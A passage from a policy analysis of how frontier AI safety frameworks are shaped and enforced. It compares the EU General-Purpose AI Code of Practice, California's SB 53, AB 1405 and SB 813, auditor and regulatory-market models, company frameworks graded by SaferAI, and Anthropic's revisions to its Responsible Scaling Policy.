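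The AI Office can afterwards demand more information and evaluate the model itself, powers it has been able to use since August 2026. Soder and Prović add that it can ultimately call for a model to be taken off the market. For models already on sale in August 2025, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) puts the start of enforcement in August 2027.

These powers allow an adequacy review, which no American state law provides for. If the AI Office thought that a 60-point threshold left too much risk, it could argue that the company had failed to mitigate a systemic risk under Article 55, even if it had followed its framework perfectly. The company would reply that it had a written justification and that no law sets a lower number. The AI Office would have the stronger case if it had its own evidence, such as tests showing that a 30-point improvement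 already lets beginners do serious damage.

Signatories must also review their own frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if something important changes, to assess both whether they have complied with the framework and whether it is adequate. This is better than assessing only compliance, but a company about to make a major release is unlikely to conclude that it has been accepting too much risk.

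If the trial result were 25 points and the developer wanted to raise the threshold to 30, it would have to record how and why it changed the framework and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. It would not have to wait for a reply. The chapter requires a company to confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but does not clearly apply that deadline to later updates. California gives developers 30 days to publish a change, so European officials would hear of it sooner, though the public might not.

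The public generally sees less under the European code than under California law. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. California requires companies to publish the framework itself, with redactions. Journalists and researchers can't point out weaknesses in material they don't see, so the European arrangement depends more on the AI Office, which gets the whole document.

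The chairs recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and raising pay to compete for experts. They had written the chapter assuming it would cover only 5 to 15 providers, which would give the unit roughly 7 to 20 staff per provider. But the Act's computing threshold covers a growing number of models. Soder and Prović put the number at about 33 in July 2025, and the chairs cited estimates of hundreds within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, officials could spend much of their time on models no longer near the frontier.

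### Who signed

Twenty-six companies signed the code in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Several signatories are small companies that probably have no model large enough for the Safety and Security chapter to apply, so the signatures of a few large developers matter most for frontier safety.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, which it said created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Article 55 still applies to its models, so Meta has to show the Commission by other means that it assesses and mitigates systemic risks. It can write its framework without the chapter's four-step procedure if it can defend the result.

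xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Whether the Act permits this is unclear. It expressly lets companies without systemic-risk models sign up to the general duties alone, but it doesn't mention the reverse. The Commission accepted xAI's choice anyway. In practice, then, the EU has three codes, and a company can pick among them.

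The willingness of most leading developers to sign can be read in two opposite ways. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) expects the code to shift companies toward safer practices. A skeptic could answer that developers signed because the text resembled what they already did. Both views have some truth, since Soder and Prović observe that the chapter mirrors existing company policies while making them more specific. Independent evaluation and reports to a public authority add real obligations for a company that previously answered to nobody outside it.

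### Policy choices outside the legislature

Critics on both sides have accused the drafters of changing the law. Companies complained that the code added duties beyond those in the Act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that it narrowed the Act's scope, in a letter for the group that had complained about late changes. Both complaints can be right about different provisions. The drafters made outside testing the normal rule, while the Act's preamble presents it as an option. They also put four risks permanently on the list but left harm to fundamental rights to case-by-case judgment, although the Act names fundamental rights alongside health and safety.

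These were policy choices. Whether manipulation deserves as much attention as biological weapons depends partly on values, and expertise in machine learning doesn't qualify anyone to decide that for 450 million people. The EU's treaties reflect this concern by allowing legislators to delegate only the non-essential parts of a law to the Commission. The same concern applies to the code, although the rule doesn't apply directly because a voluntary code is not a delegated law.

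Signing the code is voluntary, as its defenders usually point out, but refusing is not easy. A company that refuses invites closer scrutiny. Soder and Prović also expect the code to show how the Commission will interpret the Act for everyone, so even a company that doesn't sign would be unwise to ignore it.

Soder and Prović argue more convincingly that the drafting process itself gave the code some legitimacy. They cite surveys in which 82 percent of American voters said that technology executives could not regulate themselves, and 63 percent thought that government regulators did not understand new technology well enough. Most wanted universities, ethicists and civil society to take part. Independent experts who listened to a thousand participants come closer to this than a company or an agency working alone. But the surveys covered Americans, not Europeans, and being heard is different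 from having a vote. Soder and Prović acknowledge that participation could become merely for show.

Elected governments had a say at the end, through the AI Board. It had three weeks to assess a long technical text that large companies were already preparing to sign. Rejecting the code then would have left companies without guidance when their legal duties began. The Parliament was consulted on every draft but had no vote on the final code. If the code turns out to be too weak, the chairs can cite the AI Office's legal advice, the AI Office can cite its independent experts, and governments can say they only judged whether the text was adequate.

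The objection is weakest for technical detail. Parliament has no reason to debate the length of an encryption key, and a statute that fixed one would soon be out of date. The objection is stronger for the list of risks, which legislators could have negotiated quickly themselves and could still amend.

The drafters mostly avoided choosing how much risk Europeans should have to accept. The Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, the chapter requires them to make those risks "acceptable", and each provider decides what that means. Critics who say that the experts took over the legislators' role have overlooked this. If unelected experts should not decide how much danger the public must tolerate, it is hard to see why a company that profits from the model should. The drafters probably had no mandate to set a limit for the whole EU, but Parliament and the member states did, and they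 set none when they passed the Act.

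## Standards bodies and auditors as authors of the content

A law can also leave the content of a framework to a standards body, which publishes methods for companies to follow, or to an auditor, who judges whether a company has followed them. Both may understand the technology better than a legislature. But AI companies supply many of the experts who write standards, and they usually pay the auditors, so they can regain control over decisions that a law takes away from them.

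### Industry practice as a legal yardstick

According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. For frontier AI, the industry consensus comes largely from the companies the law covers. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an association that publishes guidance on safety frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites the forum among its sources when it calls such frameworks a best practice.

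Suppose the forum's members all test for biological risk with 40 people, because that is as many as they can recruit in the weeks before a release. Forty people then becomes the consensus, and the imaginary developer can meet it without changing anything. Nobody has had to ask whether 40 people are enough to reveal a dangerous model, and by the earlier arithmetic they probably aren't. A newcomer that planned to test with three employees would still fall short of the consensus, so a reference to industry practice can bring the weakest developers closer to the average. But it gives the average developer little reason to improve.

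The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops standards but doesn't regulate companies, is more independent. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework sets out how an organization can map, measure and manage risks from AI, but NIST deliberately didn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate. The imaginary developer could follow the framework faithfully whether it set its threshold at 20 points or 60.

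Standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC can carry the most legal weight, because following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance. The European Commission, a public authority, requests the standard and must publish a reference to it before the presumption applies. Committees of experts, many of them from companies, negotiate the text by consensus, which lets a well-organized group delay or weaken a strict rule. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce praises standards bodies for convening thousands of specialists "over many years", a long time in a field where developers revise their frameworks annually.

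Of the five content decisions, standards bodies are most likely to take over the one about evidence, by specifying how to run a test or how many people it needs. In mature fields such as computer security, they can also specify measures. They seldom decide how much danger the public should accept.

### Full marks for an empty framework

For an auditor, the easiest yardstick is the developer's own framework. Suppose the imaginary developer replaces its four provisions on biological weapons with these three:

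1. Before each major release, the company will assess biological risk by methods that it considers appropriate.
2. The head of safety will read the assessment and decide whether the model needs more safeguards.
3. The company will keep a record of the decision for five years.

The developer then lets three employees question its new model for an afternoon. The head of safety reads their notes, decides against further safeguards and files a one-page record. A compliance reviewer finds the required assessment, decision and record, and reports full compliance. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether three employees could have recognized a dangerous model in an afternoon, and would fail the framework.

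A more careful competitor could do worse in the compliance review. If it had promised to recruit 40 people and two dropped out, the reviewer would have to record a deviation. Anyone comparing the two reports might conclude that the careless company was more reliable. The audit Illinois requires is a compliance review, so it has this weakness.

Homewood and colleagues deliberately limit their paper to compliance reviews and make a good case for these reviews. Research in other fields suggests that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and staff sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior managers. The reviews may also benefit competitors. Some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have released, so proof that a rival is keeping its promises could reduce the pressure to release an untested model. Anthropic and the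 Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

A developer has to pay the reviewer, give up employees' time for interviews, and have lawyers oversee what the reviewer can access. Some of these expenses are no lower for small developers, so reviews are harder for them to afford. Reviewers can also be a security risk because they may learn how a developer protects its model weights. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies from 2000 to 2020. That is only about 12 a year, but the theft of a frontier model's weights could do more harm than most of them. Developers can limit the risk by tracking which files reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

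How much a review achieves depends heavily on its design. The paper offers three levels of ambition for each of six design questions. The lowest and highest are:

| Question | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with domain experts |
| What do they examine? | Public documents and organization charts | Also internal procedures, daily practice and technical systems |
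| How do they assess compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | A summary of the report |
| What happens after a breach? | No delay to any action | Delay to certain actions until the company complies in key areas |
| When? | Ad hoc | Every 12 months |

A minimalist review would provide little assurance even under a good framework, because a reviewer who sees only organization charts can't tell whether the developer ran its trial.

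The choice of assessment method can give the reviewer a share in writing the framework. To turn "methods that it considers appropriate" into controls, which are specific steps that a reviewer can check one at a time, someone has to decide what appropriate testing involves. If the reviewer insists on 400 participants and on specialists who don't know which plans came from people with the model, it has made a decision about evidence that the company had avoided. But a company that pays for a voluntary review will probably want to agree on the controls first, and it could refuse the reviewer's requirements.

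Adequacy reviews pose a different problem because nobody yet knows how to do them well. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same framework is adequate. That possibility is a reason to publish their reasoning, but it hardly justifies checking only whether the company filed its record.

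### California's two laws on auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two acts that regulate auditors instead of developers. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organization, for auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. The table draws on the enacted texts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

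| Question | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who recognizes auditors? | Government Operations Agency, through a public registry | The same agency, by designation |
| Who writes the audit criteria? | Auditors use "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist | Applicants propose their own metrics and methods; the agency writes the criteria for designation |
| Who pays? | Normally the audited company | Normally the assessed company, at market rates that can't depend on the result |
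| What is compulsory? | Registration, for anyone who audits the controls that a company needs to comply with state law | Nothing for developers; auditors choose whether to apply |
| Deadline in the act | January 1, 2029 | January 1, 2028, for the agency's criteria |

An executive order of September 18 moved some of these deadlines up by about a year, according to Mondaq.

Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires a developer to hire an auditor, although Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that California could not expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer might still want an audit in case someone sues it over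 harm from a model, because SB 813 makes an audit that follows a standard identified under the act relevant evidence in such a case, though not conclusive.

The audits that AB 1405 covers are mostly compliance reviews. They examine the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A frontier developer complies with SB 53 largely by following its own framework. The auditor must list any gaps in the evidence and recommend ways to correct deficiencies, which could expose some careless testing. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and the act doesn't require the company to adopt the recommendations.

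A designated verifier under SB 813 could go further, because the agency must consider whether the verifier can assess both the paperwork and the risks of a model. A developer that hires a verifier no longer decides alone what evidence to use, since the verifier brings its own metrics. The developer still sets the thresholds, the measures and the acceptance criterion, and it can choose not to hire a verifier.

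Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given private bodies more of these decisions. In 2025, the bill let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, with each body following its own plan for reducing risk to an acceptable level. In a lawsuit over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become one of these bodies, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*. Fathom would then have been selling certification, and the legal protection that came with it, to the companies it assessed.

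By July 2026, lawmakers had replaced this plan with a seven-member public commission. The commission would have written a minimum standard for legal compliance and a more demanding advanced standard. Under the advanced standard, an auditor would have judged whether a developer's safeguards were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate. The state would have written criteria for adequacy reviews, although developers could still have avoided them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the Chamber of Commerce's objection that seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI.

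That objection has some force for a commission that covers everything from hospitals to banks, but much less for one that covers a dozen frontier developers with similar products. Lawmakers dropped the commission anyway. The agency must still convene working groups to help identify standards, and these must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. If no suitable standard exists, auditors will have to devise their own. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, recommended in 2024 that auditors in this position show their work so that others can evaluate it.

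### A market for regulation

SB 813 grew out of an idea called regulatory markets, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their scheme has four steps:

1. The government sets the outcomes that companies must achieve.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Each company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
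4. The government checks the private regulators and withdraws the license of any that let their clients fall short.

Under a system of competing private regulators, the government decides which risks matter and how much of each is acceptable, and the private regulators work out thresholds, measures and evidence. The developer makes none of these decisions alone. Competition is supposed to reward regulators that find cheaper or better ways to reach the government's targets. California kept the state's recognition of private verifiers but left out the required outcomes and the duty to hire a verifier.

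The main objection is that verifiers compete for clients, and a developer may prefer a lenient verifier. Suppose two verifiers each charge $1 million. One requires a 400-person trial that delays a release and costs the developer $5 million in sales, while the other accepts a 40-person trial that causes no delay. The developer saves $5 million by hiring the lenient verifier. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, but it doesn't stop a developer from switching verifiers the next year. Each client matters to a verifier because there are only about a dozen developers. A verifier with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

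Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest grades to many mortgage securities that later failed, and the issuers of those securities had chosen and paid the agencies. To guard against similar leniency, Hadfield and Clark would let the government withdraw a regulator's license. This works only if officials can tell when the regulator's clients miss their targets. If the target is to prevent a rare catastrophe, officials might not find out until after the disaster unless they ran their own tests.

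AB 1405 deals with more obvious conflicts of interest. For example, auditors may not review their own work or assign an employee to audit something that employee was responsible for at the same company in the past 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for a year after the audit. According to CalMatters, the enacted text only forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job while they are taking part in the audit. Auditors who hope to work for the company afterwards therefore still have a reason to be lenient.

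Bauer-Kahan has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favor of standards for independent evaluators. Anthropic has suggested paying evaluators from government or pooled funds so that none depends on one developer. That would reduce the financial pressure on evaluators, but developers could still favor lenient ones if they kept the right to choose. Having a public agency assign evaluators would solve that problem but would remove most of the competition that regulatory markets are meant to create.

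### A self-regulator for frontier AI

With only one body, developers could not choose a more lenient one. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that American brokerage firms must generally join if they deal with the public. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must normally approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

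This arrangement includes the approval step that Braithwaite considered essential and that the American state laws omit. A body with the same powers over AI could take all five decisions away from individual developers. It would propose a threshold for all developers, and a public agency would accept it or send it back, so the imaginary developer would no longer choose between 20 points and 60.

The industry would still write the first draft, and a few large companies could dominate the drafting. FINRA has about 3,000 member firms, while an AI equivalent might have a dozen. Expelling one of the three largest would be hard if it paid a large share of the budget. Established developers could also write rules that mainly burden their competitors, such as companies that release their model weights. A body with few members can still work well, as the nuclear industry's institute did with the backing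 of a public regulator that could shut down a plant.

In September 2026, CNN reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. According to Rubio-Licht, the talks concern testing, so the new body would take over part of the decision about evidence. It would take over more only if a bad result could stop a release. Without that power, or a public agency to supervise it, the body would resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA.

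Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models instead. Rivals have the expertise, but each would have a commercial reason to find fault with the others, or to be lenient in return for the same treatment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change how companies behave. She also wants standards for measurement, ways to report failed checks to people outside the company, and a duty to fix what the testers find.

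### The White House Accord

In late September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a nonbinding White House Accord. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

The accord leaves all five decisions with the developers. Because it is voluntary, a company can choose an agreeable auditor, limit the review to compliance and ignore the findings. The imaginary developer could plausibly honor the pledge while keeping its three empty provisions and using a reviewer who confirms that it filed the record. Meta signed the accord after refusing to sign the much more demanding European code.

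The pledge could still matter if lawmakers build on it, as California did with voluntary frameworks. A bill that only made the accord's audit compulsory would still let developers decide what their frameworks contain. A discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026 would go further by requiring licensed verifiers to assess whether a developer's framework is adequate, as well as whether the developer complies with the law.

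## What developers wrote when the choice was theirs

Companies wrote their first frameworks before any state required one, so they show what developers promise when nobody else sets the content. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these frameworks. Most of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. Six other companies, including Mistral, had promised a framework at the Seoul summit or soon after but had not published one.

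The researchers used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. They scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, giving more credit for a firm promise than for a phrase like "may consider".

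Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could have promised much more without devising new provisions.

| Decision | What most frameworks contained | What was missing |
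|---|---|---|
| Which risks are covered | Two to four familiar kinds of risk | A process for finding unfamiliar risks |
| Which thresholds trigger action | Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" | Numbers |
| Which measures follow | Some security measures and safeguards against misuse | Concrete measures against loss of control |
| How much remaining risk is accepted | Words such as "severe" and "acceptable" | A probability attached to a level of harm |
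| What evidence must show it | The company's own tests, with outside checks mostly optional | A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports |

None of the twelve real companies stated a limit on successful attacks comparable to the imaginary developer's one in a thousand.

A few companies did give numbers for harm. xAI set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost. But neither company said how likely such an event would have to be for it to withhold a model. Two developers could use the same definition even if one tolerated a 10 percent chance of a thousand deaths and the other tolerated only a one-in-a-million chance.

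The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) similarly describes OpenAI's thresholds as mainly qualitative, with no clear link to particular tests, except for a more quantitative threshold on automating AI research.

### What the grades can't show

The grades measure how specific a framework is, not how safe it would keep anyone. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a company had set a threshold, but not whether the threshold was low enough. If the imaginary developer raised its threshold from 20 points to 60, its score would barely change. The grades also don't measure whether a company keeps its promises.

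Rankings depend on what the grader counts. Meta scored 21 percent here and Google DeepMind 20, but another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 because it looked beyond the frameworks. The researchers also disclose a conflict of interest. SaferAI helped G42, which finished third, write its framework.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leading the field. Some of these provisions may have been easy to promise, because a company with less capable models risks little by making an ambitious commitment it may never have to carry out.

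Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, so companies could also object that the comparison is unfair. This is a reasonable defense of low scores for analyzing risk, where even a framework combining the best provisions would score only 39 percent. It is a weaker defense for governance, where such a framework would score 75 percent and the median company scored 20. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, but only G42 described a full management committee for AI risk, and seven of the twelve companies didn't mention internal audit. Those companies could have adopted a known practice but chose not to, or at least chose not to promise it publicly.

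### Whether the European code led or followed

The drafters of the EU's code could see most of these frameworks while they worked. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including frameworks and the reports that accompany new models. For most of the draft's safety and security measures, it found relevant passages in documents from at least five companies.

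This suggests that the drafters mostly followed the industry in deciding what a framework should discuss. It doesn't show that five companies already complied, because a relevant passage might contain only a statement that the company may consider something, rather than a firm commitment. The researchers also say that their report is not a guide to legal compliance.

The grades help show where the code went further than the companies had. Companies mostly treated outside testing as optional, but the final code requires it, with exceptions. Most companies described their thresholds loosely, while the code requires measurable ones. No company had committed to searching for unfamiliar risks before release, and the code requires a procedure for identifying risks beyond the four it names. In each case, the drafters removed some of the companies' discretion over a subject they already wrote about.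 But the drafters let companies decide how much risk to accept, the subject on which the companies had been vaguest.

### Two companies on biological weapons

Developers' thresholds for the same danger can be hard to compare. The table shows Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) next to version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (2025), as quoted by Stelling and colleagues. It leaves out Anthropic's separate, higher threshold for novel weapons.

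| | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | The model gives "uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Measures | Filters, access controls and security at least as strong as those already in place | Safeguards that the company "may" apply |
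| Acceptance criterion | A "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe; Anthropic expects to meet this but doesn't guarantee it | A "holistic" judgment that balances safety with innovation and can take account of the risk competitors already pose |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the policy | An "appropriate governance function" |

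Suppose each company ran the imaginary trial and found the same 15-point improvement. Anthropic would have to decide whether 15 points is significant help, and whether a written plan is good evidence that someone could make a weapon. Google DeepMind would have to decide how much uplift counts, and in which scenario. Either company could conclude that its model had or had not crossed the threshold, and an outsider with the same figures could not prove it wrong.

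Anthropic's text is still more informative. It describes the people Anthropic is worried about, such as those with an undergraduate science degree, and commits the company to keeping protections that already exist. An outsider could check whether the filters were still in place.

There is a serious argument for leaving out the number. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are out by the time such trials finish. Anthropic therefore applied its stronger safeguards as a precaution.

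That explains why a threshold of exactly 20 points might give false comfort, but not why a framework should leave out what happens when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic could have written its own precaution into the policy as a rule that the safeguards apply if tests can't exclude the danger.

### What the legal duty changed

On December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document called the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control.

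Two months later, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy and dropped some of those risks. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, that the new version no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons or mentions cyber operations, and that Anthropic gave no reason. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include nuclear weapons and autonomous cyberattacks, so Anthropic must still address them in the framework it publishes under that law.

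The statute also covers smaller disasters than some companies had in mind. An attack that killed 500 people would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it would far exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The legislature decided little about what the frameworks must say, but its choice of which risks to cover seems to have mattered.

There is less evidence that the law made thresholds or safeguards stricter. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of its compliance framework because they considered the voluntary policy more comprehensive. This evidence covers only one company, and others may have responded differently.

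Splitting the document in two could also affect which promises the state can enforce. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it handles statutory definitions in separate compliance frameworks. If only the compliance framework counts as its framework under SB 53, breaking a promise in the voluntary policy wouldn't by itself breach the duty to follow a published framework, though the Attorney General might still sue over a misleading statement. A developer that wanted to limit its legal exposure could put its ambitious promises in the voluntary policy and only modest ones in the compliance framework. Nothing public shows that Anthropic had this motive. The boundary between the two documents is also unclear, because Anthropic acknowledges that the voluntary policy may serve some regulatory requirements.

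### Thresholds that disappeared

A company that can revise its framework still controls its contents after publication. Stelling and colleagues compared versions from two companies that changed their frameworks during the study, and in both cases some commitments became weaker.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards. In the final version in August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. It also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. In July, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. The imaginary developer did something similar when it raised its line after a bad result. This timing doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, but the company gave no public justification that would rule this out.

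Google DeepMind's changes were less dramatic. Version 2.0 of its framework set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with a general reference to governance, and added the provision that lets it weigh its own risk against its competitors'.

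Some of these edits may be sensible, since a company can learn that an early threshold was badly chosen. It may also keep stricter rules internally than it publishes. Unless the company explains an edit publicly, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed a mistake or weakened a commitment.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic made the largest known revision and explained why. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, contains no such commitment.

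The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes keeping its current protections against chemical and biological weapons. At higher levels of capability, the old policy would have required security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model's weights, but this is now only a recommendation for the industry.

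Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments to act. Federal action on safety had been slow. And some of the safeguards at the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report that found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

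Its main argument is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development and the careful one will lose its influence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same point to *TIME*, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

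The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Williams and Freund found that this exception grew over time. In 2023, it applied to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it applied if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

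Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first but became more favorable. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public pledge would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. If Anthropic instead admits to high risk in a report while defending a release, that won't cause the same alarm. They also worry that other companies will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But they doubt Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could have meant expensive safeguards or a halt.

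Others were less forgiving. Some people had taken the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. This criticism seems fair even if every argument for the rewrite is right. The exceptions to a promise that reassures the public and influences legislation should be in the main text, and Anthropic had put this one in a footnote.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic offers more disclosure. It will publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead. Some goals are specific, such as building, by January 2027, a method of attacking its own biological filters that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that goal as completed in October 2026, so Anthropic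 both set the goal and judged the result. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only in narrow circumstances, such as when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information.

Williams and Freund argued that a company with this view of competition should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In June 2026, it proposed that frontier developers answer to a government agency with the authority to act on their test results (Anthropic, 2026). In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation on testing, auditing and the pace of development.

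Anthropic has also slowed down without a pledge requiring it to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. Amodei said the training delay was not a response to any particular danger. A company that pauses voluntarily also decides when to resume.

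Neither SB 53 nor the EU code would have prevented the rewrite. Both require a developer to explain a change to its framework, but not to get permission for it. Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons for the change on the day the policy took effect, well within the 30 days that California allows.

The code preserves part of what Anthropic dropped. Because Anthropic has signed the code, it still can't release a model in Europe that fails its own acceptance criteria, whatever it deletes from its voluntary policy. It could loosen those criteria but would have to justify them to the AI Office. California has no equivalent rule, so a developer there is bound to pause only if its own framework requires it.

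## Whether developers follow their frameworks and what happens when they do not

A framework protects people only if the developer follows it. The earliest evidence on whether AI companies keep their safety promises dates from 2023, when they made several to the White House that no law required them to keep.

### Promises without a penalty

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to eight White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to let outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behavior, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could do. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

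*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on the eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. The researchers searched what each company itself had published by the end of 2024, and gave it a point only if they found enough evidence that it had kept that part of its promise.

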